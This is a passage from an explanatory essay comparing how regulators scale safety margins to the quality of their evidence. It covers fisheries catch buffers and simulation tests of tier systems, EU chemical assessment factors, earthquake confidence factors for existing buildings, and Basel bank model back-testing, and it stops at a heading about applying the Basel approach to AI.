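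Anyone can check such a rule, and it needs no estimate of error, but it still implies a P*, even if nobody chose one. Redfish and blue warehou, which take the 5% and 15% cuts, would both be category 3 stocks on the US west coast. If their estimates were as uncertain as the 2014 rules assumed for that category, a 5% cut would leave about a 49% chance of exceeding the true figure, and a 15% cut about 46%. Lowering the chance to 40% would take the full 31% cut.

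ICES used a fixed cut in its 2012 method for stocks with a survey index but no full assessment. Scientists scaled the previous catch advice by the recent trend in the index, capped the change at 20% in either direction, and took off a further 20% if they didn't know whether the stock was in good condition. Suppose the previous advice was 1,000 tonnes and the index had halved. The trend alone would give 500 tonnes. The cap would raise that to 800, and the fixed cut would lower it to 640.

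The cap stops a noisy survey from causing large swings in catches, but it also delays the response to a real decline. In this example, the two safeguards together leave the catch higher than the survey trend alone would. ICES has since replaced the method for many of these stocks. Its newer rules also use the lengths of caught fish, cut catches further when the index is low, and apply multipliers that scientists chose by simulation.

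For some stocks that have no assessment and no sign of trouble, the Gulf of Mexico council bases the buffer on how much past catches vary. It sets the overfishing limit at average landings plus two standard deviations, and the default ABC at the average plus one. If landings average 100 tonnes with a standard deviation of 10, the limit is 120 and the ABC is 110. If the standard deviation is 30, the limit is 160 and the ABC is 130. The noisier record leads to a larger percentage cut from the limit and a larger permitted catch.

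The council's rule describes the default as a 16% risk of exceeding the limit. This is the chance that catches will exceed a limit of 120 or 160 tonnes if they vary around the ABC as they did in the past. It does not reflect uncertainty about whether 120 or 160 tonnes was the right limit, which the west coast's P* addresses.

### Starting from a low percentile

US managers of whales, seals and other marine mammals put the caution in at an earlier step. They calculate a potential biological removal (PBR), the number of animals that people may kill each year, by accident or otherwise, while still letting the population reach or stay at a healthy size:

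PBR = Nmin × ½Rmax × Fr

Nmin is a deliberately low estimate of the population, Rmax is the fastest rate at which the population could grow, and Fr is a recovery factor between 0.1 and 1, with lower values for endangered populations. Ralston and colleagues note that managers set Nmin at the 20th percentile of the latest abundance estimate, so there should be only a one-in-five chance that the true population is smaller.

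Suppose two surveys each produce a best estimate of 10,000 dolphins, with a maximum growth rate of 4% a year and a recovery factor of 0.5. If the first survey's coefficient of variation is 20%, Nmin is about 8,460 and the PBR is 85 animals. If the second survey's is 80%, Nmin drops to about 5,530 and the PBR to 55.

The cut follows directly from the precision of the survey, so nobody has to put either population in an evidence tier. A fishery that accidentally kills dolphins therefore benefits from any improvement in the survey. But on the west coast, a better survey reduces the percentage cut only if it leads scientists to use a lower sigma, for instance by moving the stock up a category.

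The mathematics is otherwise much the same. The west coast ABC is also a percentile of the distribution of the true limit, either the 45th or the 40th, so the mammal rule is mainly a more cautious choice of percentile. For a fish stock with a sigma of 0.36, using the 20th percentile would cut the limit by 26%, compared with 4% at the 45th. For baleen whales, the International Whaling Commission's procedure calculates a range of possible catch limits and picks one near the 40th percentile.

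### The same stocks under three sets of rules

The tier systems sort stocks in broadly similar ways, but their buffers differ much more. The table shows each system's default cut for three of the Australian stocks that Dichmont and colleagues placed in tiers.

| Stock | Australia (SESSF) | US west coast, 2014 | ICES, 2012 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| School whiting | None | 17% | None |
| Redfish | 5% | 31% | 20% |
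| Blue warehou | 15% | 31% | 20% |

The ICES figures assume that scientists had no other evidence that the stock was in good condition.

With a starting figure of 1,000 tonnes, boats could take 950 tonnes of redfish under the Australian rule and 694 under the American one. With the same P* and the sigmas now in force on the west coast, the American figure would be 602 tonnes.

These percentages overstate the difference in caution, because the two systems apply them to catches calculated for different targets. A US overfishing limit is the catch at the fishing rate that should produce the largest sustainable yield. The Australian rules aim for the most profitable stock size, which managers take to be 48% of the unfished size. That is usually larger than the stock size that produces the largest yield, so the Australian figure includes some caution before anyone applies a multiplier. A regulator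 who copied the 5% without the cautious target would get much less protection.

### Errors that sigma misses

The Lenfest Ocean Program's *Buffers for Scientific Uncertainty in Stock Assessments* describes buffers as a way to account for both uncertainty and bias, and says it is unclear how large they should be. The P* formula accounts only for uncertainty, because it assumes the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high.

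If a method tends to overestimate the limit by 30%, a sigma of 0.36 and a P* of 0.45 leave about a 73% chance of exceeding the true limit. More sampling can make this worse if it reduces the scatter but not the bias. With a sigma of 0.10, the formula cuts the limit by only 1%, and the chance of exceeding the true limit rises above 99%, though the council would still believe it was 45%.

The west coast's minimum sigmas prevent the buffer from shrinking that far. But the minimums are based on how much assessments disagree, so they don't account for errors that all the assessments share. If every team assessing a stock assumes the same wrong natural death rate, their results may agree closely and all be wrong.

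The assessments for Alaska's crab fisheries understated their uncertainty, so sigma was too small and the formula produced buffers close to zero. The high P* of 0.49 also contributed. At that P*, a sigma of 0.10 takes less than 3 tonnes off a limit of 1,000, and even the west coast's original sigma of 0.36 would take off only 9. The scientists thought the crab buffers were too small and enlarged them by judgement.

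Judgement of this kind has since become more organised in Alaska. Scientists there fill in risk tables for individual stocks to help decide whether to go below the maximum ABC, according to the CCIEA team (2024), which studies the ecosystem off the US west coast. The tables cover concerns that the assessment leaves out, but a bad score doesn't increase the buffer by a set amount. That lets scientists respond to a bias they suspect but can't measure, though it also prevents anyone from working out what probability of overfishing the enlarged buffer is supposed to achieve.

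## Testing whether the tiers carry equal risk

Managers can learn little about whether their buffers are the right size by watching one fishery, because nobody knows the true population and a stock can take decades to collapse or recover. Fisheries scientists therefore test the rules in simulations to see whether a stock with a poor assessment and a large buffer is about as safe as one with a good assessment and a small buffer, as risk equivalency requires.

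### How management strategy evaluation works

In a management strategy evaluation (MSE), testers simulate both the fish and the people who manage them.

1. The testers build an operating model, a simulated population or ecosystem in which they always know the true number of fish.
2. They generate the data that real scientists would have, with realistic errors such as misread ages or poorly measured discards.
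3. They run the stock assessment on those data alone, without using the true population.
4. They put the result through the harvest control rule, including any buffer, to get a catch limit.
5. Simulated boats go fishing, and may catch more or less than the limit allows.
6. The remaining fish grow and breed, and the testers repeat the cycle for the next year, usually for several decades.
7. The testers run the whole simulation many times with different random errors, and count how often the true population was below the limit reference point.

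Suppose analysts test a procedure by running 20 simulations of a stock and scoring 30 years of each. If the stock is below the limit in 60 of those 600 years, the procedure carries a 10% risk, the most that Australian policy allows.

Because the testers know the true population, they can detect errors that every assessment of a stock shares. An MSE also follows the effects of errors over many years, while the P* formula covers only one year at a time. An overestimate one year leads to too large a catch, which shrinks the stock, and the next assessment may correct the mistake or repeat it.

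Managers can use the results to set buffers. If a tier carries a 20% risk, the testers can enlarge its buffer until the risk drops to 10%, then see how much catch is left. Dichmont and colleagues recommend this approach, ideally for each stock separately, though the computing would be impractical in regions with many stocks. The council for Alaska's crab fisheries drew on a similar analysis when it chose its default P*.

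The results are only as reliable as the operating model, so testing AI tiers this way would first require a simulation that people could trust. Even a good model of current sea conditions may become outdated. Roux (2022), in *Risk Equivalence in a Changing World*, warns that climate change adds uncertainty, which changes the risks of management decisions if nobody accounts for it. A buffer tuned to past conditions could then be too small.

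Most tests have also covered only part of a tier system. When Dichmont and colleagues reviewed the field, no jurisdiction had tested a whole system, including how it assigned stocks to tiers. Australia had done the most, simulating the individual rules for several species.

### The Australian test

Dichmont and colleagues tested the Australian tiers on a version of the computer model Atlantis that represented the whole ecosystem off south-eastern Australia. It divides the sea into 71 areas with up to five depth layers, and includes currents, predators and prey, and fleets that decide where to fish. The team simulated 1980 to 2005 with the actual catch limits, then used the tier rules to set limits for the next 45 years.

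The team chose 14 species or groups of species, from fast-growing whiting to slow-breeding gulper sharks, and ran each one under every tier's rules, regardless of its real tier. This tested every rule on the same fish with the same random errors. They applied the rules under test to only one species at a time and kept the limits for the others at their 2005 levels. They ran each combination of species and rules 20 times. They used the expanded set of Australian tiers but left out tiers 0 and 2, which the fishery wasn't using, and tested two versions of tier 5.

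The table shows the share of the last 30 years in which the true population was below 20% of its unfished size. The median is the value for the species in the middle of the ranking.

| Tier | Main evidence the rule uses | Median risk | Range for the middle half of species | Median risk with limits on yearly change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full assessment of the population | 0% | 0–4% | 0% |
| 3 | Ages of caught fish | 0% | 0–19% | 0% |
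| 4 | Trend in catch rates | 0% | 0–16% | 0% |
| 5 | Average length of caught fish | 8% | 0–31% | 6% |
| 5-SAFE | Overlap between the fleet and the species' range | 30% | 3–69% | 19% |
| 6 | Catch compared with its past maximum | 70% | 12–100% | 48% |
| 7 | Several warning signs for a group of species | 94.5% | 21–100% | 73% |

The tiers did not carry equal risk. Under tier 7, the median species was below the limit for almost all of the scored years, while under tiers 1, 3 and 4 it was never below the limit in those years.

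Risk varied widely between species within the same tier. Under tiers 3 and 4, about a quarter of species had risks above Australia's 10% standard, even though the median was zero. Under tier 7, about a quarter had a risk of 21% or less. The team found that the data-poor rules could work adequately for large, productive stocks, but that small or slow-growing stocks needed cautious catches from the start.

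A high risk can reflect slow recovery of an already depleted stock rather than the collapse of a healthy one. Some species were already below the limit in 2005, so the team left the first 15 years out of the score to give them time to recover. Under tier 1, the median depleted species took 10 years to get back above the limit. Under tier 5 it took 23 years, and under 5-SAFE and tiers 6 and 7 it did not recover within the 45 years.

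The fleet didn't benefit from the extra risk either. The team compared catches with those under an imaginary manager who knew the exact size of the stock, and gave less weight to later catches. The median was 83% of that benchmark under tier 1 and 29% under tier 7. Boats caught more at first under the data-poor rules, then less as the stocks shrank.

### Bias and slow responses

Much of the extra risk came from bias. Under most of the data-poor rules, the assessments underestimated how heavily boats were fishing compared with the target rate, so the rules set catches too high. The bias appeared as early as the first year of the projection, when the fish stock was the same under every tier but the data-poor tiers generally set higher catch limits than tier 1.

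The data-poor rules were also slow to lower catch limits. Dichmont and colleagues measured how long each rule took to do so after the stock had declined enough to justify a cut of more than 10%. The shortest possible delay is about two years, because scientists have to collect the data and assess the stock before managers can change the limit. Tier 1 mostly took about that long, while 5-SAFE and tiers 6 and 7 took more than four years.

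Tiers 6 and 7 were slow partly because they rely on simple triggers, such as a catch approaching its historical maximum, and call for a proper assessment only when one is tripped. In the simulations, the triggers typically tripped fewer than ten times in 45 years, and often did not trip even for stocks that began the period depleted. The highest past catch may also be a poor guide to a safe one, since boats could have been overfishing when they took it. Real fisheries might do worse, because the team assumed that the data for the extra assessments would always be available.

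Limits on yearly change had mixed effects. In the test, a catch limit could not change by more than 50% in a year and stayed the same if the proposed change was 10% or less. These rules reduced the median risk in the data-poor tiers by blocking large, unjustified increases, but they delayed cuts in catch limits for declining species. ICES saw the same pattern in its own simulations.

### Adding the buffers

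The first test compared the tiers' basic rules. In a companion test, Dichmont and colleagues added buffers to tiers 1, 3 and 4 for the same 14 species or groups. They compared Australia's fixed cuts with cuts based on the US west coast method, and tested each with and without the limits on yearly change.

| Tier | Australian cut | Average US-style cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 8% |
| 3 | 5% | 13% |
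| 4 | 15% | 18% |

The US-style cuts used a P* of 0.40 for every tier and depended on how much successive assessments of the Australian stocks had differed. They were smaller than the 31% cut applied to data-poor stocks on the US west coast, partly because the Australian assessments differed less. For eastern pink ling, whose assessments were especially consistent, the US-style cut in tier 4 was 10%, smaller than the Australian cut.

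The US-style buffers came closest to equal risk. With them, a species' final stock size usually differed by 5% or less depending on which tier's rules applied. The gap was more than 10% with the Australian buffers and could reach 20% or more with no buffers. When the team combined US-style buffers with limits on yearly change, no stock that started above the limit reference point fell to it. Depleted stocks also recovered fastest under the US-style buffers, though total catches were slightly lower.

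No system fully equalised the risk, and the team couldn't tell why the US-style buffers did better. Basing the cuts on uncertainty may have helped, or the cuts may simply have been larger. Dichmont and colleagues thought the Australian approach might have done as well with larger cuts. A further test could give every species the same 8%, 13% and 18% cuts and check whether adjusting them for each species improves the results. Until someone does that, the existing results are better evidence for larger buffers than for the US formula.

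Eastern gemfish and gulper sharks were below the limit throughout the scored years under all three tiers, with or without either type of buffer. Gulper sharks failed to recover even under the imaginary manager who knew the exact size of the stock. Lowering a catch limit does little for a species that boats can't avoid catching. Boats fishing for other species still caught less than 50 tonnes of gulper sharks a year, which was enough to stop such a slow-breeding animal from recovering when its natural death rate also varied.

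### Why tier 3 was riskier than tier 4

Australia makes a smaller cut in tier 3 than in tier 4 because it treats the ages of caught fish as better evidence than catch rates. In the simulations, however, tier 3 was generally riskier. Depleted species took a median of 31 years to get back above the limit under tier 3 and 20 years under tier 4. Tier 3 was also riskier in earlier single-species simulations, so the result doesn't depend on the ecosystem model alone.

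Part of the explanation is how each rule turns its data into a catch. In tier 3, scientists estimate the current fishing rate from the ages of the fish, then scale the current catch up or down to reach the target rate:

recommended catch = current catch × (1 − exp(−target rate)) / (1 − exp(−current rate))

Suppose boats are catching 1,000 tonnes, the true fishing rate is 0.4 and the target is 0.2. The rule should cut the catch to 550 tonnes. If scientists wrongly estimate the current rate at 0.25, the rule allows 820 tonnes. Australia's 5% buffer lowers that only to 779 tonnes, which is still 229 tonnes too much.

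The age pattern also reflects several years of past fishing, so a recent change may take time to show up. Dichmont and colleagues found that tier 3 responded more slowly than tiers 1 and 4 and was especially sensitive to changes in a species' productivity or its interactions with other species.

In tier 4, the recommended catch depends directly on the catch rate, which scientists average over the latest four years:

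recommended catch = target catch × (current catch rate − limit rate) / (target catch rate − limit rate)

With a target catch of 1,000 tonnes, a target rate of 100 kilograms a day and a limit rate of 40, a drop to 70 kilograms a day halves the recommended catch to 500 tonnes. At 40 or below, the rule allows no catch. The rule therefore cuts the catch sharply when the stock declines, provided the decline shows up in catch rates. Where boats can keep their catch rates high as the stock shrinks, tier 4 might do much worse.

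How well tier 4 works also depends on which years scientists use to set its targets, and its place in the ranking of evidence doesn't reflect that choice. The default was 1996 to 2005, but for several species the team used a more cautious baseline of 1986 to 1996, as real managers can. Tier 4 sometimes rebuilt depleted stocks faster than tier 1 with the more cautious baseline, but not with the default.

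### Equal risk by which measure?

The ranking of the tiers also depends on which outcome managers care about. In the first test, the median risk of falling below the limit was zero under tiers 1, 3 and 4. But in the same runs, the tiers differed widely in how often stocks were below the target, which was 48% of the unfished size. Without limits on yearly change, the median species was below the target 65% of the time under tier 1, 94% under tier 3 and 83% under tier 4. A stock that varies evenly around its target would be below it about half the time.

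Tier 3 was the most profitable. Without limits on yearly change, the median discounted profit was $343 million under tier 3, $275 million under tier 1 and $162 million under tier 4. A manager who cared mainly about profit might therefore prefer tier 3, even though it left more stocks below their targets.

The measured risk also depends on the period. About 15 to 20 years into the companion test, the chance of being below the limit reached 60% in some cases, and tier 3 again did worst. Only the US-style buffers consistently reduced this earlier risk. An average over the last 30 years can obscure a bad stretch like this, and it excludes the first 15 years.

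In the US, P* is the chance of catching too many fish in a year, while Australia's standard concerns how often the stock is too small. Setting the same P* for every tier therefore wouldn't guarantee that they all met the Australian standard.

### Newer rules in Europe

By 2014, ICES had found that the rules for its lower categories did not keep the risk equal. Dichmont and colleagues describe a test in which ICES scientists withheld more and more of one stock's data, which pushed the stock into lower categories. Nobody had yet used an MSE to test the size or duration of the 20% precautionary cut.

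The rfb rule, one of the newer ICES rules, combines survey trends, fish lengths and a safeguard for low biomass without a population model (Fischer 2021, *Consideration of risk limits for fisheries management with limited data*).

Fischer, De Oliveira and colleagues (2023), in *Risk equivalence in data-limited and data-rich fisheries management*, then compared the newer data-limited rules with the standard ICES rule for stocks that have a full assessment. They simulated European plaice, Atlantic cod and Atlantic herring under each. The data-limited rules did not carry a higher risk of depletion. The general versions of these rules led to lower catches, but versions tuned to each stock produced catches comparable to those under the standard rule.

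This is compatible with the Australian results for tiers 6 and 7, because the rfb rule uses survey trends and lengths, while those tiers rely heavily on catch records and simple triggers. It suggests that scientists can use simulation to design a rule that uses moderate data and is about as safe as one with a full assessment. But a rule tuned to three simulated stocks may not suit a real one that behaves differently.

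The data-rich rule could also fail, with a higher risk of depletion when the simulated managers used poorly chosen reference points. A top-tier stock with plenty of data and a good assessment can therefore still be at risk if managers aim for the wrong population size or fishing rate. Fischer and colleagues suggest that managers consider the simpler rules even for stocks with good data.

### Buffers compared with thresholds

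Managers can also build caution into a rule by reducing the fishing rate as a stock shrinks. Under Australia's tier 1 rule, boats can fish at the full target rate when the stock is above 35% of its unfished size. Below that, the rate falls in a straight line to zero at 20%, so a stock at 27.5% gets half the target rate. A 15% buffer, by contrast, cuts the recommended catch by the same share whatever the state of the stock.

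*Implementing the precautionary approach into fisheries management* (2022) compared the two approaches for overfished stocks. The researchers ran more than 80 control rules on three stocks with contrasting life histories, under several levels of scientific uncertainty. Thresholds and buffers each reduced both the risk of overfishing and the expected catch. The catch lost for a given reduction in risk depended on the species, the level of uncertainty and the details of the rule. Some combinations of thresholds and buffers offered a better trade-off than others, so a regulator should judge a buffer together with the rest of its rule.

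*An Evaluation of Rebuilding Policies for U.S. Fisheries* also suggests that the design of a rule can matter more than the quality of the assessment. In its simulations of policies for rebuilding depleted stocks, changing the quality of the assessment slightly affected how well each policy worked but didn't change their ranking. An earlier study, using a model without random variation, had found that two simpler policies could rebuild an average overfished stock within ten years. But when the newer simulations included uncertainty, the existing policy did better overall.

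### When the measurements are poor

A more basic criticism is that standard rules treat each new estimate as true and then correct for error with a fixed cut. In *Resolving the measurement uncertainty paradox in ecological management*, Memarzadeh and Boettiger (2018) argue that this can fail even when the errors are fairly small.

They were responding to an odd result in the economics of fishing. In 1979, Reed proved that random variation in a stock's growth generally doesn't change how many fish managers should leave in the sea. In 1986, Clark and Kirkwood added uncertainty about the size of the stock and found that it could justify larger catches. But to make the problem solvable, the two assumed that managers knew exactly how many fish remained after each season, which removed most of the measurement error they were trying to study.

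Memarzadeh and Boettiger compared three ways of setting catches:

- **A fixed cut.** Managers take 80% of the catch that the standard fishing rate for maximum sustainable yield would allow.
- **Constant escapement.** Managers leave a fixed number of fish in the sea and let boats take everything above it. If the estimate is below that number, they close the fishery.
- **Planning that models the error.** Managers keep a running estimate of the stock, with a range of uncertainty around it, and update it after each measurement. They choose the catch that should produce the most value over the long run, allowing for what they might learn later. The method comes from robotics, and its technical name is a partially observed Markov decision process.

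Suppose managers want to leave 50 units of fish in the sea, and their last four estimates were 51, 54, 49 and 51. Under constant escapement, they would have allowed catches of 1, 4, 0 and 1. If the next estimate were 75, they would allow a catch of 25. The earlier estimates give reason to suspect that 75 is too high, and the planning method takes them into account.

The researchers ran 100 simulations of each approach with measurement errors of 0%, 10% and 15%. With no error, constant escapement and the planning method did almost equally well. As the error grew, average stocks fell under constant escapement and the fixed cut. At 15%, constant escapement left fewer fish than the fixed cut and earned less, and many of its stocks went extinct. The planning method kept the average stock close to its target, and its catches were worth nearly as much as the best result with perfect measurements.

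Overestimates and underestimates were equally common, but overestimates can do more harm. After an underestimate the fleet loses some catch, which it can make up later, whereas a run of overestimates can reduce a stock so far that it never recovers. The 15% error was modest compared with the scatter between real west coast assessments, which is about 36%.

The planning method also did almost as well as possible when the researchers set it to assume 15% measurement error but the measurements were in fact perfect. Assuming too much error did little harm, which would be useful for stocks whose measurement error nobody has estimated well.

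The simulations don't show that real tier systems would fail in the same way. The fixed-cut rule kept boats fishing at the same rate even when the stock was small, whereas Australia's tier 1 rule and the main rules for Alaskan crab reduce the rate. The fixed-cut rule also did badly with no measurement error, because random changes in growth alone pushed the average stock well below its target. The planning method had the correct model of population growth and unbiased measurements, but bias was one of the main problems in the Australian tests.

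Real catches are also weak evidence for the argument. *Four conservation challenges and a synthesis* attributes the collapse of the Argentine hake fishery to harvest rules that ignored sampling error. But Memarzadeh and Boettiger found that the historical hake catch almost always exceeded what any of their three approaches would have recommended, so better planning would have helped only if the fleet had followed it.

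Modelling the error does not always help, either. *Which States Matter?* compared planning with and without it for a sea otter population, using 20 simulation runs. Allowing for error gave better results at first, but the two approaches did equally well in the long run. The otters multiplied quickly, and poor observations affected only two of the model's population categories.

The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation, because a planner has to consider every possible sequence of catches, population changes and measurements. Several of the cases listed in *Partial observability and management of ecological systems* kept the problem small by using only two or three possible states, such as extinct or surviving for a tiger population. Newer algorithms can handle hundreds of states, but a realistic model of a fish stock has to include many age groups and growth that may change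 with the climate. Machine learning may help, and *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design in complex fishery* (2024) applies it to the design of control rules.

Fleets might also find the planning method hard to accept. Under the west coast formula, anyone who knows the overfishing limit, sigma and P* can check the result with a calculator. The planning method bases the catch limit on the whole history of measurements, so the same estimate can lead to different limits in different years. Memarzadeh and Boettiger describe MSE as an approximation to full planning. MSE compares only the rules that people think to include, but it can test them on much more complicated populations, and managers can choose a rule that the fleet can check.

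## Graded margins in chemicals, buildings and banking

Regulators of chemicals, existing buildings and banks also require wider margins where the evidence is weaker. A chemical company can use a smaller margin if it runs longer tests on more kinds of organism, an engineer if they inspect the building more closely, and a bank if its risk model's forecasts have proved accurate.

### Chemicals: assessment factors

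In the EU, companies that make or import at least 10 tonnes of a substance a year must estimate the concentration below which it is unlikely to harm wildlife, called the predicted no-effect concentration (PNEC). The method comes from the European Chemicals Agency's *Guidance on information requirements and chemical safety assessment* (2008). Assessors take the lowest relevant result from laboratory tests and divide it by an assessment factor, which gets smaller as the evidence improves.

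Short-term tests usually measure the concentration that kills or affects half of the organisms. Long-term tests cover growth and breeding, and often report the highest concentration with no detected effect. Suppose short-term tests of a solvent give 12 milligrams per litre for fish, 4 for water fleas and 9 for algae. The table shows what happens in fresh water as the company adds long-term tests.

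| Tests available | Lowest relevant result (mg per litre) | Factor | PNEC (micrograms per litre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term tests on fish, water fleas and algae | 4 | 1,000 | 4 |
| Plus a long-term test on water fleas | 0.8 | 100 | 8 |
| Plus a long-term test on algae | 0.8 | 50 | 16 |
| Plus a long-term test on fish | 0.5 | 10 | 50 |

The long-term fish test gave the lowest result, yet the PNEC tripled, because the company no longer needed such a large allowance for what it hadn't tested. The PNEC would have fallen only if the fish result had been below 0.16 milligrams per litre.

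To lower the factor, the company also has to run a long-term test on the organism that was most sensitive in the short-term tests. Here that was water fleas, so a long-term test on fish alone would have left the factor at 1,000 and the PNEC at 4 micrograms. Without this rule, companies could get a smaller margin by testing whichever species they expected to be hardiest.

The factor allows for differences between laboratories, between and within species, between short and long exposure, and between the laboratory and the wild. It doesn't depend directly on how precise each test was. ECHA warns that a test with few organisms or very variable results may miss an effect that matters. Such a test will tend to make the substance look safer than it is, and if assessors accept it as reliable, they reduce the factor by as much as they would for a better test.

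For the few substances with enough data, assessors can use a statistical method that resembles the P* formula for fish. The method requires long-term results for at least 10 species from eight groups. Assessors use these to estimate how sensitivity varies across species, find a concentration that should protect, say, 95% of them, and divide that concentration by a factor of 1 to 5. Critics call the choice of percentile arbitrary.

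The EU bases the amount of testing a company must do on the tonnage it handles, which is a rough guide to how much could end up in the environment. It then uses the resulting evidence to set the margin.

### Buildings: knowledge levels

Engineers who check whether an old building could survive an earthquake often don't know how strong its concrete is or where its steel is. BSI's *BS EN 1998-3:2005* (2005) is the British version of Part 3 of Eurocode 8, the first European standard for these checks. It defines three knowledge levels, based on how much engineers know about a building's dimensions, structural details (such as reinforcement and joints) and materials.

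To estimate what the building can bear, engineers divide the average strength of its materials by a confidence factor. The last column shows the result for concrete with an average strength of 20 megapascals (MPa).

| Knowledge level | Typical evidence on details and materials | Confidence factor | Strength used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | No detailed drawings or material records; engineers rely on the building practice of the time, plus a few inspections and tests | 1.35 | 14.8 MPa |
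| 2: normal | Incomplete drawings and the original material specifications, with a few checks, or extended inspection and testing | 1.20 | 16.7 MPa |
| 3: full | Complete drawings and original test reports, with a few checks, or comprehensive inspection and testing | 1.00 | 20 MPa |

Good records can replace much new testing, provided engineers check that the records match the building. At level 1, engineers may use only simpler, linear methods of analysis. If their few tests show that the material is weaker than the old construction standards suggest, they have to test more extensively.

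At level 3 the confidence factor has no effect, although engineers still apply a separate safety factor to the strength of important parts that could fail suddenly. National authorities decide how much risk to accept by choosing how strong an earthquake a building should withstand. To prevent significant damage to ordinary new buildings, they usually choose an earthquake so strong that there is only a 10% chance of a worse one in 50 years. This keeps the tolerance for risk separate from the quality of the evidence, as with sigma and P* in fisheries.

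One weakness is that the confidence factor changes only the assumed strength of the materials, even when engineers mainly lack information about the structural details. If they have tested the concrete thoroughly but can't find out how the joints are reinforced, the building stays at a lower knowledge level and they assume weaker concrete. That may not adequately account for a badly built joint.

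The three confidence factors, 1.35, 1.20 and 1.00, are the first edition's recommended values, and each country can set its own. BSI's *Eurocode 8* (2025) replaced that edition in September 2025, though the UK won't withdraw the old one until 30 March 2028. The new edition keeps the knowledge levels, but its chapter on gathering information has no separate clause on confidence factors.

### Banking: a margin that depends on the record

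Banks hold capital to absorb losses on their trading. The Basel Committee, an international group of banking supervisors, writes rules that let some banks use their own risk models to calculate how much they must hold. National supervisors enforce the rules.

The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires these banks to back-test their models by comparing past forecasts with what happened. Each day the model estimates a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. A day with a bigger loss is an exception, and an accurate model should average 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days. A day with missing figures also counts as an exception, so a bank can't improve its score by leaving out unfavourable data.

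The number of exceptions determines a multiplier on the capital that the model calculates. If the model's average figure is €100 million, the bank holds at least €150 million with four exceptions and €200 million with ten, before other charges.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Multiplier implied by a bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 1.50 | – |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 | 1.70 |
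| 6 | Amber | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 | 1.94 |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | 1.99 |

The last column follows reasoning in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that losses exceed the estimate on 2% of days instead of 1%. If daily results follow a bell curve, the estimate has to rise by about 13% to bring that share back to 1%, and raising 1.50 by 13% gives 1.70. The committee says it also took account of "fat tails", meaning that extreme losses are more common than a bell curve predicts. But its multipliers are almost the same as those from a bell curve, so they add little for fat tails.

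The committee chose the zones by calculating the chances of rejecting an accurate model and of accepting an inaccurate one. An accurate model has a 10.8% chance of producing five or more exceptions through bad luck. A model whose estimates hold on only 97% of days has a 12.8% chance of producing four or fewer, and the chance rises to 43.9% if they hold on 98% of days. No single pass mark keeps both kinds of mistake rare, so the amber zone covers results that could come from either an accurate or an inaccurate model.

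This system grades a model by its record, regardless of how much data went into it. A model built on 20 years of prices and one built on two years get the same multiplier if each has six exceptions. Grading by record helps supervisors detect bias, because a model that consistently underestimates losses will accumulate exceptions even if nobody knows what is wrong with it. Counting tests or data points might not reveal the problem.

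But supervisors can only grade a record if outcomes arrive often. Fisheries scientists never observe the true population, so they have no equivalent of a bank's daily loss to check their estimates against. Even in banking, some losses are too rare to back-test. Banks have to estimate an amount that default losses should exceed in only one year in a thousand. The Basel Committee accepts that robust direct back-testing is impossible at that standard and has banks rely more on stress tests and other indirect checks.

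A model may also have a good record because the year was calm. Banks calculate capital for a period of market stress, but the back-test covers the past 12 months, so a model can stay in the green zone without having been tested under those conditions.

### Extra charges for thin data

The Basel rules do grade the amount of data in one place. A bank's model depends on many risk factors, such as interest rates, share prices and exchange rates. The Basel Committee lets a bank keep a risk factor in its main model only if the bank can find enough real prices for it, from trades or from quotes that somebody was committed to honour. The bank needs at least 24 prices a year, with no 90-day period containing fewer than four, or at least 100 in the past 12 months.

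If a risk factor fails, the bank must hold separate capital against it, calculated from a stress scenario at least as severe as the one used for the main model. According to the Basel Committee, a bank that can't produce a scenario its supervisor accepts must assume the maximum possible loss, and therefore faces the largest capital charge.

A bank that passes the count must also show that the data it uses to fit the model are suitable. If they aren't, the supervisor can exclude the risk factor.

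Trading can dry up across whole markets in a crisis, so many risk factors could fail the price count together just as banks are losing money. Surveys and toxicity tests mostly don't have this drawback. The committee allows supervisors to relax the price count in extreme cases, but not in a way that lowers capital requirements.

### How far anyone derived the numbers

| Field | What earns a smaller margin | Margin, from weakest to strongest evidence | Basis for the numbers |
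|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Longer tests on more kinds of organism | Divide the test result by 1,000, falling to 10 | Experience and judgement |
| Buildings | Closer inspection, more testing, better records | Divide strength by 1.35, falling to 1.00 | Recommended values that countries can change |
| Banking: model record | Fewer exceptions in 250 days | Multiply capital by 2.00, falling to 1.50 | Calculated error rates and agreed cut-offs |
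| Banking: thin data | More real prices | Separate stress charge, then entry to the main model | An agreed minimum count |

The chemical factors cover a much wider range than the others, partly because assessors have to extrapolate further. They use tests on a few species to protect a whole ecosystem, while engineers sample the building they are judging. The range is also wider because long-term results, which are usually lower, replace short-term ones. In the solvent example, the factor fell a hundredfold but the PNEC rose only 12.5 times.

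Of the three fields, banking has the most clearly derived margins. The amber zone starts at the number of exceptions where an accurate model would have that many or fewer at least 95% of the time, and the red zone starts where it would do so 99.99% of the time. These cut-offs were a choice, but given them, anyone can recalculate the zones and come close to the multipliers.

The minimum number of prices is harder to justify in this way, because the rule doesn't link 24 or 100 to any rate of error. The committee has also changed the test. The 2016 version required 24 prices a year too, but allowed no more than a month between consecutive prices, according to *FRTB Risk Factor Eligibility Test (RFET)* by the financial software company Clarus.

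Of the three fields, chemicals has the most candid account of where its factors came from. EcoShape's *PEC PNEC approach* (2020) summarises the EU's 2003 guidance, which said that the factors came from experience and lacked strong scientific validity. They were meant to make an unacceptable effect unlikely, not to guarantee safety. According to the text hosted by ECHA, the EU had revised the guidance after using it to assess about 100 existing substances and hundreds of new ones. Those assessments provided a lot of practice in applying the method but did not test whether the resulting concentrations protected ecosystems.

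A factor that rests only on expert agreement can still be useful, because companies can see which test would lower it and two assessors with the same results should usually reach the same figure. But a factor of 50 doesn't correspond to a known probability of harm, so regulators can't tell whether a substance with a factor of 1,000 and one with a factor of 10 carry equal risk. West coast fisheries managers have a similar problem with the sigmas they doubled and quadrupled for data-poor stocks.

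### A Basel-style proposal for AI

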